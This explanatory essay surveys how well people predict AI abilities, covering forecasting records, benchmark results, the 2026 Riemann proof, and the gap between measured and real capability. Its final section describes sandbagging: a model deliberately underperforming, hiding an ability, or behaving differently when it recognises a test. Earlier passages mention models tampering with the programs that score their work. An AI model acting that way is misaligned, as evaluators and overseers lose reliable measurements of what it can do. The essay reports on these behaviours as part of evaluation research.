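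Early models often gave no usable answer to questions they couldn't handle. Later models more often gave plausible but wrong answers, so users lost a warning that the model had failed. In a second experiment, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could see were difficult. They were reliable only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist would presumably catch more of the chemistry errors.

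### Carlini's quiz

In August 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini put a quiz online called *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*. He made it because he suspected that many people who spoke confidently about what language models could never do didn't know what current ones could do. Players see a question and estimate the probability that GPT-4 answered it correctly.

The quiz scores each prediction by its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A player who always says 50% scores 0.69, and one who is 99.9% sure and wrong scores 6.9 on that question. Carlini's results page shows what appear to be players' average scores for each question. On seven of the questions, these range from 0.94 to 2.39, all worse than always saying 50%.

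An average log loss of 2.39 doesn't necessarily mean that most players were wrong, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If every player were 99.9% sure, only about 35% of them would have to be wrong to produce that average. One player's results include two near-perfect scores of 0.001 and a 6.908 on a question about the populations of US states. The averages most clearly show overconfidence.

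Carlini invited visitors to send in questions that revealed surprising strengths or weaknesses, so the quiz results don't show how well people would predict GPT-4's performance on ordinary questions. A collection of surprises will make any predictor look bad, much as Armstrong's choice of conflicts did. Carlini also warns that the quiz covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, and that later models probably behave very differently.

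### The models of 2026

That warning applies to all three projects. Nobody seems to have repeated them with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether people have become better at predicting language models after several more years of using them. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from slightly newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a list of failures does not show how common they are.

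The evidence on whether current models still fail at easy tasks is much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

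The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into 136 families of four close variants, and counted a model as passing a family only if it answered all four correctly on each of four attempts, 16 answers in all. By that standard, the five best models passed an average of 86% of the families. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures were due to inconsistency.

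Comparing a model's score on single answers with its score on whole families of questions helps show whether its errors are random or concentrated in a few weak spots. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors were random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16), but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors are therefore concentrated, and an evaluator who tries several versions of a question has a fair chance of finding them.

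Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. This is partly because 316 of the 544 questions include a picture, but the figures still imply that questions with pictures produced wrong answers at least 1.9 times as often as questions without. More reasoning time also helped far less with pictures than with text.

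The exam cannot measure how often a model would surprise people, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it and a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. Someone who assumed that these models could do whatever a child can do would be wrong on about 2% to 4% of the exam's questions, even though the questions were chosen to expose such failures. The same assumption would have been wrong much more often about the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

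The assumption still fails on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on 85 problems of 17 kinds, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 9 problems (10.6%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%), although both were among the strongest models available in the middle of 2026. There were only five problems of each kind, so the scores for individual kinds are unreliable, but the overall gap of more than 85 points is too large to be explained by sampling error.

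For safety testing, underestimating a model may be more dangerous than overestimating it. A tester who watches a model miscount coffee mugs may decide that it can't do anything serious, and the survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that failures affect people's expectations more than successes. That inference would be reasonable for a human candidate, but Kelly and colleagues point out that models which fail at elementary tasks have also contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

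### The argument from human training data

There is good reason to expect that people can predict language models by thinking of humans. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly text that people wrote. Learning something about how people reason and react helps it predict the next line of a proof or the reply to an insult. Developers then train the model further on answers that people prefer. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned without seeing any human games, a language model learns almost entirely from human data. Imagining a fast and extremely well-read colleague might therefore work most of the time.

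Models tend to do worse on the questions that people find harder. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning, and in its experiments people failed at easy questions too. One example was where Chicago is if Ali is facing it and then turns right. When people saw the same question again after getting it wrong, their answers were moderately consistent, so at least some of the errors weren't just slips.

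The argument also suggests that the resemblance should be weakest in the tasks people describe least. Hardly anyone writes down how they count mugs or follow a loop with their eyes. This may be part of why models that write fluent essays are so poor at these tasks, though developers also train them on pictures.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that a model can reproduce human answers to familiar questions without responding as people would to unfamiliar ones. A small change of wording can reverse a question's meaning, and the paper finds that similarity of wording predicts a model's answers better than similarity of meaning does. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also finds that people and models generalise differently, but in almost the opposite way. Its human participants easily extended a pattern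 based purely on form, while the models, to the extent they succeeded, relied on similar meanings.

The two papers studied different tasks, so both could be right. Together they give testers a reason to doubt the human comparison in unfamiliar situations, but no simple rule to replace it.

A more direct test of the comparison concerns models' tendencies instead of their abilities. Training a model to show one trait can change others as well. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, forecast these side effects under various assumptions. When it assumed that traits go together as they do in human psychology, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the results, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The best of the other approaches reached about 0.35, but repeated runs of one of them varied between 0.29 and 0.35,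 so the human comparison did about as well as the rest. None of these approaches did very well. Forecasts were better when Claude could see how the same training had changed a different model, which suggests that measurement is a better guide than analogy. People might do better or worse than this AI forecaster.

So the human comparison has some value for language models, more than it would for AlphaZero, and it is a reasonable starting point for an evaluator with no test results. It may become less useful over time. AlphaGo also began by learning from human games, and it found move 37 after further training against itself. Developers now train language models partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards any method that reaches the right answer, whether or not a person would have used it.

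### Uneven systems and smarter ones

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open problem that models' abilities may have a different "shape" from human ones. The experiments on language models support this, and they show that people who expect a model's abilities to have the human shape will trust it with some tasks it can't do. Self-anchoring would also make people underestimate models, but the experiments provide less evidence about this because they mostly looked for misplaced trust.

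But having uneven abilities is different from being smarter than people. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't do anything else, yet people predict it easily because its abilities never change and everyone knows what they are. Much of the difficulty in predicting language models may come from how new they are and how often developers replace them. If so, practice and published test results would help, whereas they wouldn't if the problem were that people couldn't follow the system's thinking.

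None of these experiments included a task beyond human ability. The researchers needed questions with known answers, and took many of them from exams written for people or made them deliberately easy. They also asked only whether a model would succeed. Carlini's quiz, for example, didn't ask players to predict what GPT-4 would do with a goal, a budget and a week to work.

As models improve, predicting their success on such questions becomes almost trivial. Someone who knows nothing about how the models work can already predict the results of any of the five best models on *Humanity's First Exam* with at least 96% accuracy by always guessing that the model will answer correctly. If a system never failed, anyone could predict its scores perfectly and might still be unable to predict what it would do next.

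## Forecasting records: what experts and skilled forecasters expected of AI

Forecasters cannot test the systems they make predictions about, but their numbers stay on record, and many have now come due.

Many of the forecasts were too low, but more ordinary mistakes than thinking of AI as a sped-up human can also produce low forecasts. Some people see scores rising and do not extend the trend, perhaps because the test looks hard. Others extend it correctly but start from data that is months out of date. Any of these mistakes can lead to the same number, so the best evidence of what went wrong is the reasons forecasters write down. Not everyone writes any, and people can be mistaken about why they believe something.

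### Test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. Forecasts for 2023, made after that result, were closer.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Four of these questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

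| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave the Olympiad result the lowest probability and the reading test the highest. Forecasters who judged difficulty by human standards would have ranked them the same way, since most adults can answer questions about a story and very few could win an Olympiad medal. But AI systems in 2022 were also much further from Olympiad gold than from good reading scores, so forecasters who looked only at the systems' scores could have produced the same ranking.

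The participants expected far too much of green technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a simple program that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to clearly beat the trend program. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Simple rules do well on such questions, so the result does not show that extending the trend would have predicted AI well.

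Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025 run by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the answers of the survey's 421 participants. The figures in brackets in the first column include OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added some weeks after the survey opened.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
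| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The median forecaster expected AI to exceed that score within a year, and it did.

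The two groups are hard to compare. The 2025 participants were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three, and most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they were unusually interested in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. That belief doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, since participants who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. For forecasts one year ahead, knowing the latest scores may matter more than having an accurate overall view of AI.

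### What the forecasters wrote

A few dozen participants explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found two common reasons for low forecasts. Some participants said that the benchmark was hard and did not extend the trend in its scores. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins security competitions can probably attack computers too. Companies published high scores anyway, but these participants may have been quite right about what AI could do.

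Forecasters who wrote "The benchmark is hard" may have been applying the sped-up-human model. The tasks come from competitions for professionals and are hard for people, and the forecasters may have assumed they would be hard for AI too. They may instead have meant that the AI models of 2024 had failed most of the tasks. The rationales are too short to tell which.

Participants made the opposite error on SWE-bench, forecasting higher scores than models reached. This is easier to explain. They argued, reasonably, that companies train their models for this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Some had even started from the old figure of 55%, which should have made their forecasts too low.

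Company revenue offers a cleaner way to measure how much damage an old starting point does. The median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year:

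- Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion.
- Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion.

For a forecaster who tripled the old revenue figure, starting from that figure accounts for $5.1 billion of the $16.3 billion shortfall, a little under a third. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year. These participants extrapolated from a trend that then sped up, and understanding how an AI thinks would not have helped them much.

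### Forecasts that expired early

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts repeatedly, so researchers can see when forecasts become outdated. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 people from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had each solved only one, but together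 they had solved three different problems. Anyone who had looked at their combined results would have started from 20% and found the jump less surprising.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a success rate of 80%, the best time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

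It is possible to work out how fast the experts expected the time horizon to double. About 8.4 months remained in the year, so:

doubling time = 8.4 / log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 7 months

In early 2025, METR had reported a doubling time of seven months for the previous six years. It had also noted that the more recent doubling time was closer to four months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 6.4 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' median therefore looks like an extrapolation at the outdated seven-month pace. Experts who reasoned in different ways could have produced the same median, so this is only a guess about what individuals did, but it explains the number without assuming anything about human minds.

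### Knowledge of biology

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how language models might affect the risk of a man-made epidemic. It had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the experts expected this after 2030. By the time the study came out, tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done it.

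Experts who predicted that an existing capability was more than five years away were mainly unaware of what AI could already do. Few biologists had reason to follow model releases closely, and a year-old impression of chatbots was badly out of date by then. Their expertise may have made the error worse, because troubleshooting draws on practical knowledge that virologists acquire over years at the bench, and they may have assumed that a machine would need as long.

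AI Digest's participants did follow model releases, and they underestimated the same danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many participants argued that helping to develop new threats would be too hard for a model. Epoch AI thinks they were right about this but wrong about the help for beginners.

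In their rationales, these participants concentrated on AI as a brilliant weapons scientist and paid too little attention to AI as a patient tutor, a role that doesn't require genius. Imagining a superhuman expert can lead people to overlook dangers that require only human ability.

### A prize for mathematicians

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help solve one. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter putting it at 10% or less.

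Many of those who gave low forecasts based them on how hard humans had found the problems. One mathematician wrote that gifted students solve Olympiad questions in an afternoon, while these problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Others counted one solution in 25 years.

That count of one solution in 25 years works out to a 4% chance each year. From September 2025, a steady 4% a year gives about 9% by the end of 2027, just under 20% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost exactly match the experts' medians, although the rate comes from a period when people did the work and the experts were asked about AI. The match may be a coincidence, since the individual forecasts varied so widely. Still, it means that the median expert added almost nothing to the historical rate through 2030 to account for AI's contribution.

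The argument from careers resembles the sped-up-human model but leaves out the speed. The low forecasters compared AI with an ordinary human working at ordinary speed. Even if a problem takes a human career, a million copies of a good mathematician, each working at ten times human speed, could put in 250,000 forty-year careers of work on it within a year. Someone who took Amodei's country of geniuses seriously would have given a much higher forecast than the panel did.

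Some other low forecasters thought that language models only match patterns and that the problems would need "entirely new architectures". One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative mathematics at all. High forecasters pointed to rising test scores and to a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

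The superforecaster Dan Mayland explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He knew that AI can excel at what people find hard and fail at what they find trivial, so he tried not to rely too much on how hard the problems seemed to him. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. But the DeepMind statement influenced his forecast most, so his correction for human bias probably explains only part of the difference from the median.

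### What one proof can show about a 10% forecast

De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. Most mathematicians considered it the greatest open problem in their subject.

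The event doesn't prove the 10% forecast wrong, because one in ten well-judged 10% forecasts will come true. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how confident they were beforehand. Suppose someone had thought 10% and 50% equally likely to be the right forecast. The event is five times as probable if 50% was right, so they should now be 83% confident in 50%. Someone who began 95% sure that 10% was right should still be 79% sure.

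People also pick out the forecasts that failed. If ten unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening, at least one happens 65% of the time, so a panel that answers dozens of questions is bound to make a few forecasts that look badly wrong.

The second proof adds something. A 10% chance of at least one solution corresponds to an expected number of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If solutions arrived independently, the chance of two or more would be:

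1 − 0.9 × (1 + 0.105) ≈ 0.5%

Solutions to different problems are not independent, though, because a model that can help with one is more likely to help with another. The two proofs are better treated as one large surprise about how good AI had become at mathematics, with the second confirming that the first was not a fluke.

Mayland read the question's rules and found that "solved" meant recognised by the Clay Institute, which requires at least two years to have passed since publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027. By his reading, neither proof can count before late 2028, so the panel's 10% will probably be recorded as a forecast of something that did not happen. Some low forecasters cited the same rule. Only an expert's rationale can show whether a forecast of 5% came from this rule or from the mistaken belief that language models can't do creative mathematics.

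Forecasts without the two-year rule were also poor. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many users had not updated their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao followed the subject as closely as anyone. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that in October 2026 he still thought the problem was out of AI's reach and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress on it around 2050.

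Mowshowitz also describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance for a 40-day window and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Claude may have picked up human assumptions about the problem from its training data, but its failure at least shows that a forecaster doesn't need a human mind to make this error.

### Familiar tools in an unfamiliar proof

The proof could also show whether AI did something human mathematicians would not have thought of. Mathematicians have had only a couple of weeks to study it, and so far they have found evidence for both answers.

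In his announcement, Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Stepanov, who dealt with a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's method uses functions that equal zero several times over at the same point, a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another.

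The length of the chain astonished Alpöge. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested about √X successive lifts, or about a thousand if X is a million. He expected this line alone to shock other mathematicians.

Specialists also know the remaining tools by name. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among them. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. These figures are rough because his sorting relied largely on file names. He writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

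Experts could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's announcement. "It reads like it was written by an insane person," one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, adding that the computer-checked version was the only reason to take it seriously. That version is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human could reasonably claim to understand it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

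Human readers are making progress in understanding the proof, with help. Rubinstein (2026) worked with several AI models to write *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. A shorter version of the Lean proof existed within five days of the announcement. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a brief derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that leaves one essential bound unproved.

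*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison is apt in that experts could not recognise the value of what they saw. They would probably have rejected the proof's outline if a stranger had posted it. This is close to strong cognitive uncontainability, except that a proof can be checked independently, as few plans outside mathematics can. Lean's developers confirmed this one by the next day, long before anyone understood it.

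Still, the case is weaker evidence for a foreign kind of mind than it first appears. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student, he chose the direction, and *Quanta Magazine* judges that his expertise was probably necessary. Someone who knew every field of mathematics and never tired might conceivably have found the same path. The proof was finished six weeks after the first step in Alpöge's timeline, which is much harder to reconcile with the low forecasters' picture of work that takes entire careers.

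### Expecting too much

People also overestimate AI, and METR's 2025 trial is the best-known example. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but the tools increased it by 19%. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

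Outside economists and machine learning researchers did no better, predicting time savings of nearly 40%. An old baseline can't explain these errors, because the programmers were using the tools themselves. The sped-up-human model might explain them, since a fast and competent colleague would surely have saved the programmers time. So might enthusiasm, or that waiting for a machine to write code feels easier than writing it. Without detailed rationales, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

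The result soon went out of date. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but it now considers its method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial missed the work where AI helps most. Others run several AI agents at once, so the time each task takes is a poor measure of their speed.

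### Moving the date

Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly everything have mostly moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. These are different events, but the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm picture of either.

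Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have adjusted their forecast. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to the evidence they had. A failure to extrapolate explains this slowness better than any particular idea of how machines think.

For a while, the AI Futures Project instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described very rapid progress, and in mid-2026 the group estimated that actual progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The group makes its forecasts by extending measured trends, such as how much AI speeds up programmers, to the point where AI could replace programmers.

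On 10 November 2026, ten days before the Riemann announcement, the group sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. Before the revision, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

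Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The estimate starts from the present, so it avoids the old baselines that made many earlier forecasts inaccurate. But it depends on judging a speed-up correctly, which METR's programmers could not do for their own work. Most of the forecast will be checkable by January 2028.

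## Capability tests: how far measured ability falls short of real ability

A test score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model repairs a program in a test, evaluators know it can repair that program, but a model that fails might succeed if another tester changed its instructions, tools or time limit. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score and what it could do with better elicitation, such as clearer instructions or more time. If scores are too low, forecasters who extend the trend in them will underestimate what future models can do.

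The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. A model may remember an answer from its training data, or cheat by tampering with the program that scores its work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff look for signs of cheating, and several people review suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

Some of the gap comes from ordinary faults in testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 records of its own tests and found problems including refusals and broken tools, as described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A model scores zero if it refuses to attack a practice server or if its command line crashes, even though it might have been able to do the task.

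### What a better set-up adds

Even when nothing is broken, the same model can score very differently with different prompts, tools and surrounding software. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered other researchers' results on techniques that improve a finished model. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test may not be worth the same, so they converted every improvement into computing power. If developers trained a model with an amount of computing C, and would have needed C′ to train a plain model that scored as well as the improved one, then:

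compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The small model Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. With them, it beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. Toolformer's gain on those questions was therefore equivalent to using more than 20 times as much computing in training.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
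|---|---|---|
| Put a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none |
| Ask the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none |
| Train it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% |
| Train it to use a web browser | over 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% |
| Produce 100 solutions and have a trained checker choose one | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% |

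Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. They had little confidence in any single figure, because they ran no experiments themselves and the papers they drew on were not designed for this comparison. The gains are also mostly limited to particular tasks. Access to a calculator, for example, doesn't help a model answer history questions.

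These are old models, and developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and web browsing into their products, so evaluators now get those gains by default. The low cost of further training still matters, though. It was typically under 1% of the original training cost, so many people who could never afford to build a leading model could afford to improve one whose weights they had. An evaluator who tests only the model as delivered will miss what they could add. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by introducing protective measures before a model's measured ability reached the dangerous level, to leave room for improvements that nobody had found yet.

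### A hundred tries

Many tests give a model one try at each task, or a handful. If a model solves a particular task on a fraction p of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 tries. An evaluator who allows six tries, as METR does in its time-horizon tests, will see no success 89% of the time and may conclude that the task is beyond the model.

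Extra tries are only useful to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so 98 failures in 100 tries may matter little unless they set off an alarm. Someone who asks for 100 designs for a machine part and can't tell the two good ones from the rest would have to build and test them, which may be affordable for a plastic bracket but not for a jet engine.

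In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are right. They gave six models 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, and let the models keep submitting answers. On average, the first answer was right about 24% of the time. With feedback after each answer, the models eventually solved about 50% of the questions, compared with about 33% without it.

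Both figures somewhat overstate the models' ability. McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. a model that gets enough feedback that its answers are wrong can also find some right answers by elimination. This is less impressive than working them out, but it would be good enough for an attacker who gets the same feedback from a real computer system.

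The formula also requires the success rate for a particular task, but evaluators often have only an average across tasks. Suppose a model tries 50 tasks once each and solves one. If it has a 2% chance of solving each task, it would solve about 43 of them given 100 tries at each. If it always solves one task and never solves the others, it would still solve only one after 100 tries at each.

Real models are somewhere between the two. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near the limit of its ability, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) looked at repeated runs by 26 AI systems. If a system's chance of success had depended only on the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Putting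 an average score into the formula will therefore exaggerate how much extra tries help.

### More computing time

A model can also use extra computing on a single long attempt, in which it explores, notices mistakes and starts again. Evaluators usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the pieces of text (often shorter than a word) that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budgets well above the usual ones and had each model summarise its work so far when it was running out of room for more text, so it could continue.

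| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

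The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the two software tests rose little because the usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, even a 600-fold increase barely raised scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written, which it can't do with an answer to a medical question.

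The largest measured gaps are in computer security. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, at a success rate of 80%. AISI had estimated from the smaller budget that the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold increase is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. AISI also built a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

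A fixed budget also becomes more misleading as models improve. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the budget runs out first on the hardest tasks, which newer models have only just become able to do. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which would make the doubling time more than a third shorter. A forecaster who used the scores from the smaller budget would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing.

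### Models that hold back

Evaluators can reduce the other causes of the gap with more work, but a model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this because it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions, or because someone trained it to hide an ability. It might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. That could affect its willingness to cause harm more than its performance on a task.

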